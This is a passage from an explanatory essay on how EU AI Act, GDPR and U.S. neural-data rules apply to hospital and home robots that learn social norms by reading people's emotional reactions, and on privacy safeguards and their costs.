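The people the hospital robot meets in a corridor do not all have the same legal protection. Its operator may read the emotions of patients and visitors after informing them, but may not read those of nurses. The medical exception is unlikely to cover a robot that delivers linen. The European Commission discusses a similar case, in which a supermarket watches for suspicious customers, and requires the shop to ensure that it is not tracking employees. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the Commission's discussion superficial.

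A robot can't exclude all workers just by ignoring people in uniform, because the European Commission also counts contractors, trainees and volunteers as workers, and some of them wear ordinary clothes. If it did exclude all the staff, it couldn't learn from the people who know the ward's rules best. It would have to rely on visitors, who may be on the ward for the first time, to learn when not to interrupt a doctor.

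Informing patients is also difficult, because a robot's camera may capture a person's face before they are close enough to read a label on the robot, so the label would often come too late. The European Commission gives the example of a notice at every possible entrance to an exhibition room. A ward could also post notices at its entrances, but a patient who arrives unconscious couldn't read them.

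The Act probably does not require a family to tell guests that a home robot reads their emotions. The duty to inform falls on deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The robot's maker must still meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, even if no one outside the home sees the results. The European Commission says these requirements apply to a smartwatch that shows a mood reading only to its wearer.

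A home becomes a workplace when a cleaner or carer arrives, because the European Commission defines a workplace as any space where people do tasks assigned by their employer or an organisation they belong to. The ban could therefore cover the carer, but the family may still not count as a deployer. A care agency that supplied the robot would be much more likely to count as one, since it employs the carer and uses the robot professionally.

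Laboratory experiments can probably continue, because the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A company that tests a product on a working ward can't rely on this exemption as easily.

### Data protection and consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. Video of an identifiable person is personal data, so whoever is responsible for it needs a legal basis for processing it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override.

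The GDPR protects some kinds of data more strictly, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. The AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't mention identification, so an unknown visitor's frown can be biometric data under the AI Act but ordinary personal data under the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, according to a recital of the AI Act, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If courts adopted the GDPR's narrower meaning, many systems would escape the AI Act's ban. But a robot that recognises people's faces to calibrate itself to each person would fall under the GDPR's stricter rules.

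Consent under the GDPR must be informed, specific, freely given and shown by a clear act, so walking past a sign does not count. A hospital would therefore probably rely on a legitimate interest for passers-by, and would have to show that reading their faces was necessary even though it could have asked them instead. Employees can rarely consent freely, because refusing may have consequences.

A Hungarian case from 2022 suggests that this would be difficult. Budapest Bank used software to detect emotions in recorded calls, and the data protection authority ordered it to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and still found that the bank had broken the law. The authority also required the bank to weigh interests separately for employees because of their subordinate position.

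The GDPR also has a gap for homes, because it exempts purely household activities. The exemption covers a family that keeps its robot's recordings to itself, but not a manufacturer that receives them.

### Brain data

It is unclear whether the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover the use of EEG to detect error-related potentials. The European Commission counts EEG as biometric data, but an error-related potential shows that someone has perceived a mistake, which is not obviously an emotion. But the Commission takes a broad view of what an emotion is, since it bans schools from using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. A hospital that wanted nurses to test a delivery robot while wearing EEG caps would need legal advice first, even if every nurse had volunteered.

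The United States had no comprehensive federal law on neural data as of 2026, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*. The federal health privacy law covers data collected in medical care, but not data from most consumer devices. Pluribus News counts five states with neural data laws: Colorado and California (2024), Connecticut and Montana (2025), and Vermont (2026). Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature at the time of that count.

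In *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, Collins (2026) told Vermont legislators that most of these state bills and laws add neural data to the sensitive information that consumer privacy laws already protect. This approach covers a headband bought in a shop better than an EEG cap worn at work. Colorado's privacy act, for example, excludes people acting as employees from its definition of consumers.

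The states also define neural data differently. California's law covers measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems but excludes data inferred from non-neural sources, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). A robot that guessed someone's mood from a camera image would therefore not be handling neural data under that law. Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*. A wristband that measured nerve activity in the arm could fall under California's law but not Connecticut's.

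Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes proposals that would also cover information derived from behaviour, and so might apply to a robot that reads faces. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists bills, including two in Illinois, that would let individuals sue.

Few countries have specific rules on brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, but it does not bind governments.

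### Safeguards and what they cost

A robot can protect people's privacy by analysing video on board and sending nothing to its maker. This prevents a leak from the maker's servers and makes it harder for an employer to browse the footage. The AI Act still applies, because the robot is still inferring emotions. Analysing video on board also limits the choice of model, since the largest vision-language models usually run in data centres.

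Another option is to keep only measurements and delete the video. Cao and colleagues did this with the conversation recordings for the second ERR@HRI competition, giving teams 581 features "to preserve user privacy". The video features described the face and head with 43 numbers per frame, at 30 frames per second. These hide what someone looks like but still record how their face moves. They also included 512 numbers per passage that encoded what people and the robot said. One of the tasks was medical self-diagnosis, so these numbers could carry information about sensitive conversations.

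Researchers who receive only features also can't look for a glance at a phone, check a doubtful label or try better face-reading software on the original images. For the third competition, the ERR@HRI organisers therefore released raw, non-anonymised webcam video. They wanted teams to build systems that learn directly from video and cope with varied lighting, camera angles and rooms.

This could eventually produce better detectors, though the organisers' own models did little better than guessing on new people. The people in the videos had signed up for a study, but a company that collected similar footage in a hospital corridor would record some people who had not agreed to it.

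Short retention suits norm learning fairly well because a robot doesn't need to remember faces to learn a rule. It could hold video for a minute, long enough for most slow reactions, and then keep only a count, such as 10 reactions in the 20 times it passed between two people talking. But nobody could later check such a count for prejudice. To do so in the café, the designers would need to know whom the robot had been serving when people frowned, and a privacy engineer would delete that kind of information.

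Opting out is hard to arrange. To recognise the faces of people who have refused, the robot has to store their biometric data. A visible badge or wristband avoids this but singles out the people who wear one. A ward could also keep the robot out of some corridors.

Opting out can also distort what the robot learns. Suppose 100 people use a corridor and 30 of them mind when the robot passes between people. If 20 of those 30 opt out, along with 10 of the other 70, the robot watches 70 people, of whom only 10 mind. It would see objections from at most about 14% of them, although 30% of everyone who uses the corridor minds. The robot should at least treat people who opted out as missing data, and not record their silence as approval.

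### If people know the robot is watching

Even so, there is a good argument for reading reactions. People can give feedback without filling in a form or stopping what they are doing, and a robot that notices alarm in time might avoid hurting someone. It might also help people who don't like to complain. A patient who depends on the staff may put up with a robot that keeps waking her because she doesn't want to seem difficult. If the robot could read her annoyance, it could let her sleep without her having to complain.

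However, the method relies on reactions that people give without thinking about the robot's learning, and the law requires the robot's operator to tell them that it reads their emotions. Some people will then hide their feelings, as the interviews with American workers suggest. Others will react on purpose, either to manipulate the robot, as Cui and colleagues warned, or out of curiosity, like the factory participant who looked at the robot to test it.

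Suppose that after the hospital puts up notices, people hide half of their reactions to violations, and the faces they make on purpose double the false alarms. The detector in the hypothetical corridor would then catch 25% of violations instead of 50%, and give a false alarm in 10% of other moments instead of 5%. About 5% of its reports would be right, down from 17%.

These rates are guesses, and the studies of robots provide little evidence for better ones. Many participants reacted even though they knew a camera was filming them, but they had little reason to hide anything. People on a ward might also forget about the notices after a week. Their reactions would then become natural again, but the notices would no longer keep them informed.

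If people are going to send deliberate signals anyway, designers could give them a simpler one. A robot could stop when someone raises a palm, and record what it was doing. Because it would detect a gesture and not infer an emotion, this should fall outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition, even when a nurse makes the gesture. The robot would get fewer signals, but each would be much easier to interpret. But the patient who doesn't want to seem difficult might not raise her hand, so someone would still have to ask her how she had slept.
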